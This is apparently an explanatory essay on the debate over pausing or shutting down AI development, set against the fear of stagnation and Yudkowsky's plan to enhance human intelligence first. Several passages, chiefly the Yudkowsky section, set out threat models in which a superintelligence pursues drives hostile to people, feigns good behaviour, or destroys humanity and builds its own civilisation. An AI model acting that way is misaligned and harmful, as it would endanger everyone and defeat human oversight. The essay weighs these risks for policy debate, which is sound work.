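A drug trial in 2026 gives each side some support. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with specialized AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before approval. If the drug works, it will be a good example of the kind of benefit Grace had in mind. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Much of that time is spent giving patients the drug and observing its effects,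 and better drug design wouldn't necessarily shorten it. This fits the point about MRI scanners, but it also counts against the hope that superintelligence would deliver cures soon after it arrived.

In mathematics, by contrast, two recent results relied on general-purpose models. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In December, Google DeepMind announced that a team of agents running on a version of Gemini 4, guided by a mathematician, had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital. If AI had been halted at the level of GPT-4, neither model would exist unless its makers could have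 guaranteed its safety. So Webb may have been right about economic growth, but a halt at that point would have deprived science of a great deal that nobody was getting from narrow systems.

These results weaken PauseAI's position more than Aguirre's. A model that writes a proof for people to check is close to his oracle, so he could allow it under strict controls. It is less clear that he could allow the team of agents, since agents work with some independence. Neither result shows that general AI would be as far ahead in medicine, where ideas have to be tested on patients.

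Lawmakers now have to turn such distinctions into legal definitions. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The precursor list matters because a ban on superintelligence alone would not affect weaker systems. If the listed traits already describe products on sale, the bill goes well beyond what PauseAI promises in its FAQ. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

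### Whether refusing AI means opposing technology

Some of the people Grace talked to found it painful to seem to side with the Luddites, because they are grateful for what technology has done. She answers that some technologies are better than others, and that a good vision of the future should include only some of them. She argues that if AGI is highly likely to destroy the world, opposing it is about as Luddite as leaving radioactive toothpaste out of a utopia.

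Her logic is sound, but it depends on her premise about how dangerous AGI is. Someone who thinks that AGI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of curing aging would reject the comparison to toothpaste. Whether the charge of Luddism is fair therefore depends on the estimates of risk.

Elmore and De Simone go further and argue that a pause would itself be progress. In their view, people who equate progress with speed wrongly treat all technologies alike, regardless of what each one does, and wrongly assume the next one will resemble those that succeeded. Every technology so far has extended human brains and hands, they argue, whereas superintelligence could have goals of its own. They suggest comparing it instead to the arrival of modern humans in Europe, after which the Neanderthals died out.

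Pause advocates also cite the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in midair. The aircraft was recent and very complex, they argue, but people want progress in aircraft to bring safety above all. The accelerationist post on the Effective Altruism Forum draws the opposite lesson from aviation. Its author argues that planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that halting development would mostly interrupt that process. The author adds that language models have become more reliable in the same way.

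The history of the 737 MAX supports both sides. After two crashes killed 346 people, US regulators grounded the plane for 20 months while Boeing fixed it, and then it flew again. Engineers used the pause to learn from experience, but they could do so only because the crashes left almost everyone else alive. The two sides disagree about whether mistakes with AI will also be small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky thinks they won't be. According to the post, extinction from AI is very unlikely, and there is no evidence that today's models are only pretending to behave well.

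In *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from November 2024, Connor Leahy said that *The Compendium* sorts the people trying to build AGI into five groups: utopians, big technology companies, accelerationists, zealots who want AI to replace humanity, and opportunists. He described the accelerationists as basically libertarians who consider technology a moral good and therefore believe that all of it must be built and that anyone who stands in the way must be wrong.

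Andreessen comes close to believing that all technology is good. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* compares his manifesto with texts from two rival camps and finds that he equates technology with the good, treats stagnation, fear and excessive regulation as the enemy, and often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". But the more careful accelerationists weigh delay against risk, which someone who thought all technology was good would have no reason to do. By the forum post's reasoning, a year's delay would clearly be worth accepting if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay that cut it by one would not.

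The post also makes a political argument that Leahy's description leaves out. Holding back a whole society requires regulation, and regulation requires coercion, so the author starts from "a presumption of liberty, not caution", and doubts that humanity would be better off if Britain had strictly controlled the Industrial Revolution. Freedom to innovate has lifted billions of people out of poverty, and on this view anyone who wants to restrict it must first produce strong evidence.

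Pause advocates answer that racing ahead also imposes a choice on people who never agreed to it. Asked in the interview whether anyone should ever build AGI, Leahy said, "This is not a decision that I should be making". He thinks the decision belongs to humanity, or to democracy, and that no private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future. In the summary of *The Compendium*, Leahy and colleagues don't discuss who should decide, but they admit that the world is far from having the kind of global governance they want.

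Letting people choose whether to build AGI is a good answer to the charge of hostility to technology, but a weaker one to the fear of stagnation, because people with a real choice can refuse indefinitely. A critic who thinks a permanent refusal would be a catastrophe will still think so if voters approve it.

The two sides also disagree about what progress is for. In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) argued that the stakes put most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from not being dead. Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, replied in the comments that his disagreements with others often come down to values as well as facts. These include how bad it would be to delay medicine that could have saved people's aging parents, and how to judge a future that belongs to AI. He cares mainly about people alive now and in the near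 future, but to the extent that he cares about distant generations, he doesn't particularly favor humans over AIs.

On that view, progress could continue even if humanity didn't. The forum post has a similar argument: AI systems that destroyed humanity would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but they would probably build their own civilization and might spread across the cosmos. Elmore and De Simone, by contrast, worry even about a superintelligence that is on our side, because people might come to leave every important decision to it and live on, perhaps happily, as "a domesticated species".

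## Yudkowsky's alternative: smarter humans before smarter machines

Yudkowsky wants people to stop building superintelligence for now, make humans more intelligent, and let those abler people work out how to build it safely. If that works, the good future will still come, but later. The plan depends on the case for a shutdown that he made in TIME in 2023.

### The case for stopping

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argues roughly as follows:

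1. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.
2. Researchers have to succeed on the first critical try.
3. They are not on course to be ready. AI is becoming more capable far faster than anyone is learning to align it.
4. Nobody can calculate in advance which training run will be the dangerous one, and a laboratory could cross the line without noticing.

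So large training runs must stop, worldwide and indefinitely.

For premise 1, he compares humanity facing a hostile superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The comparison illustrates why humanity would lose a conflict but doesn't explain why one would start. In an interview recorded the day after the op-ed appeared, he argued that training gives an AI drives only loosely related to the ones its makers want, and that most such drives are best satisfied by a universe without people. The interviewer replied that if nobody understands how these systems work inside, Yudkowsky doesn't either, and should be less sure of disaster. Yudkowsky answered that friendly behavior would break down as the systems got smarter, though he conceded that part of his reasoning was "not airtight logic".

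Premise 3 is easier to defend. Yudkowsky writes in the op-ed that if AI developers had to meet even the engineering standards for a bridge, the whole field would have to close tomorrow. Premise 4 is why he wants to stop now. He agreed in the interview that the models of 2023 weren't dangerous. But if development stopped later, AI systems would already be more capable, and improvements in training methods would need less time to produce a lethal one.

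On these premises, the forgone benefits hardly matter, because an AI that kills everyone would deliver none of them. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching an AI with a 99% chance of killing everyone leaves people an average of 14 more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody launches one.

In 2022, Yudkowsky saw little point in restraint by the leading companies alone. Grace quotes him in a footnote as saying that even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. In his view, restraint by the powerful would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Grace thinks he presumes a world full of groups that are either trying to destroy it or badly mistaken, which she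 doesn't take for granted.

The op-ed is mostly consistent with that view, since it asks for a worldwide halt rather than restraint by a few companies. Yudkowsky had assumed that nobody would support such a halt, until friends told him that people outside the industry often responded to the danger with "maybe we should not build AGI, then". But he proposes to keep lowering the cap on computing power as training methods improve, so he expects software progress to continue, and even this shutdown only buys time by the standard he set in 2022.

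### A dispute over probabilities

In the LessWrong discussion of the op-ed, one commenter who put the chance of ruin at about 1% objected that Yudkowsky's proposals would delay life extension, which could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths or more, and perhaps cause "outright technological stagnation". The commenter considered the proposals deranged at that level of risk, but allowed that the matter was "ultimately a question of probabilities" and that everyone would want to ban the machines if the chance of ruin were 50% or more.

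Another commenter thought even a 1% risk of extinction justified several decades of safety research, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, and extinction would also mean no more children. The argument works only if those future children count. About 170,000 people die each day, so 80 million die in about 15 months. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, counting only the living would justify waiting no longer than that. A third commenter, aged 53, would have gone "full speed ahead" at 1%, but thought the risk was higher and was prepared to be one of the people who would die if AI were stopped.

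The first commenter feared stagnation partly because they believed that genes favoring intelligence were becoming rarer, which another commenter disputed, and that bioethicists might make genetic enhancement taboo. With neither AI nor enhancement, the first commenter expected centuries of stagnation. Yudkowsky would halt AI development but pursue genetic enhancement.

### What the smarter people would do

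A sane planet, Yudkowsky said in the 2023 interview, would "shut it all down and work on human intelligence enhancement". He explained that he also had human enhancement in mind when he said he might exempt AI trained only on biology, as long as nobody trained it to the point where it started talking or planning. The exemption is therefore not a concession to patients waiting for cures. He is ready to drop it, which means he puts a simple ban ahead of his own plan for what comes after the ban.

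He called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long shot, and doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people. He has kept returning to the idea, including in an interview that The Trajectory published as *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks good. Alchemists had the same trouble with making gold, but their mistakes didn't kill everyone. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. People a step or two beyond him might notice their own rationalizations and reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they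 do succeed".

AI companies hope to hand the problem to AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve it would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its answer. They say humans come "pre-aligned", with much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. The enhanced researchers also wouldn't have to become superintelligent. They would only need to be able to design a superintelligence they understood, unlike today's engineers, who grow systems they don't understand.

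A second benefit is a more direct answer to the stagnation argument. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many more very smart people would speed up science and medicine, leaving less reason to rush superintelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, similarly argues in his blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) that nobody needs to gamble on AI if millions of geniuses are already curing cancer and aging. He says he supports enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does, so his agreement isn't independent evidence.

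### Four routes to higher intelligence

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a target of many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the average. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is a score of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

Embryo selection is the method closest to ordinary practice. Companies already screen IVF embryos for disease risk, Benson-Tilsen notes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). Parents could similarly pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, but one round of selection would raise IQ only a little. Today's genetic scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, and roughly half of that variation occurs between siblings. The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of only about 3.7 points. The best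 of ten would score 5 or 6 points above the average embryo, and probably less in practice, because these scores predict differences between siblings less well than between strangers.

Germline engineering goes much further, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it is the route that will work. Scientists would edit stem cells, or put cells through repeated rounds of selection, and then make a baby from the result. He estimates that they could raise a genetic score by 10 standard deviations. A score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of √0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

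That calculation assumes that a pattern found among ordinary people holds far outside their range, and that the genes in the score cause the differences in IQ. Even if both assumptions hold, a gain of 50 points would reach his target only for a child who would otherwise have had an IQ of about 155. His 2026 essay sets a lower bar, counting a gain of 30 to 50 points as strong enhancement. The main technical obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Scientists don't fully understand how to put an engineered cell into the epigenetic state it needs to become a healthy child.

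Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen puts the "optimistic ceiling" for the gain at 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, because many of the relevant genes act in childhood and the edits wouldn't reach every brain cell. Editing tools can also damage DNA and are hard to get into the brain. In 2026 he was still asking researchers for a reasonable way to deliver them.

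Brain-computer interfaces have the least clear benefit, since nobody knows what a computer should do with a person's brain signals to help with hard thinking. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in using electrodes to link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains. He wrote in 2024 that implants offered fewer than 10,000 connections, that a major effect would probably take more than a million, and that electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded. In 2026 he was still unsure how such implants could greatly raise intelligence.

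### How long the shutdown would have to last

Strong germline engineering won't be ready in 2027, and even a child conceived early that year wouldn't turn 25 until 2052. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that $200 million to $1 billion might make it technically possible within 5 to 10 years, in which case the first of these children would turn 25 between about 2057 and 2062. Another commenter expected gains of even 20 to 30 points to take around 50 years, since doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up safely before trying more, but called this a wild guess. Current funding is far below the first commenter's figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the few backers of such work, planned to give $2–4 million to projects on human enhancement and empowerment in 2026.

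After that, the enhanced researchers would still have to solve alignment, for which Yudkowsky and Soares allow "years or decades".

Superintelligence may come much sooner than that. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks it could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's (2026) summary of a June interview with him.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the AI companies would have to close first. They write that making humans smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and can't be done alongside AI development. A moderate slowdown wouldn't be enough either. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. That might leave time for gene editing in adults if someone solved the delivery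 problem soon, but people enhanced as embryos would still be schoolchildren when the decade ended.

This answer to the stagnation argument requires a very long delay. At today's rate, about 1.9 billion people would die between 2027 and 2057, though nobody knows how many of them superintelligence could have saved. If Yudkowsky is right about the risk, building superintelligence would have killed them sooner. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has much more reason to object to the delay, and can fairly say that a good future in the 2060s or later would come too late for most adults alive now.

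### Would smarter people make AI safer?

The most serious objection is that enhanced people might build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen sets it out at length in his 2026 essay, though he doesn't accept every point he lists. He distinguishes large training runs, which governments can detect by their power use and hardware, from theoretical research, which people can do on ordinary computers. Enhancement would speed up theoretical research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas and less on money. This is a real problem for Yudkowsky's plan, because a shutdown would stop the training runs but enhancement would speed up the research that governments are least able to police.

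Smarter humans might help safety work less than they help capabilities research. A new training method can be combined with many existing systems, and dozens of teams can try variations at once. Alignment researchers have few useful experiments to run, and each has to understand the known obstacles before making progress, so adding people helps less. Persuading politicians depends more on time and legwork than on intelligence.

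Benson-Tilsen gives several replies in his 2025 essay. One is a reversal test: few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. He also argues that more capable researchers would see the danger more clearly, and that warnings from people who were obviously smarter and better informed would be harder to dismiss. He thinks that if society steers its smartest people into dangerous work, fixing that will take intelligence too.

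The reversal test is weaker than it looks, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change could disrupt them even if the present level of intelligence isn't ideal. Some evidence also counts against the hope that intelligence brings caution. Commenters on the 2026 essay estimated that between one million and 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and one pointed out that almost none of them are working on the danger from AI, even now that the warnings are public. Many may disagree about the risk or have other work they care about, but if high intelligence reliably led people to Yudkowsky's conclusions, more of them should have reached those conclusions by now.

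IQ may also be the wrong thing to raise. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who know when they are wrong, and no genetic score measures that directly. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the worry with a three-year-old given an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. He answers that judgment and wisdom are also difficult mental tasks, so greater intelligence should help with them. That's plausible up to a point, but scientists are already very intelligent, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say they often cling to pet theories.

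### Who would be enhanced, and who decides

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people could reasonably fear a power grab by an enhanced elite. They think the danger is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. In a 2026 essay, Benson-Tilsen instead assumes open access, because he thinks restricting enhancement to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Open access is fairer, but it gives up the safeguard of choosing who will work on superintelligence and allows enhancement for people who would rather build AI than make it safe.

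Benson-Tilsen grants that a baby can't consent to any of this, and suggests that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. But selecting for one trait tends to change others, as Yudkowsky warned in the 2023 interview when he discussed breeding people to be unusually nice.

Governments and scientists have already held back human genetic modification. Grace lists it among valuable technologies that people barely pursue, and she notes that China imprisoned a man who had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies. Her example helps to show that a lasting halt to AI is possible, but Yudkowsky's preferred way to end that halt requires societies to abandon one of the most durable taboos on her list.

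Yudkowsky and Soares don't require people who support a shutdown to support human enhancement too. They consider enhancement one of several options worth funding, admit that it may not work, and say people can argue about whether to ban or subsidize it once the immediate danger has passed. Postponing that argument is sensible if AI is about to kill everyone, but a critic who mainly fears stagnation would have to accept the shutdown before knowing whether the world would permit the research meant to end it.
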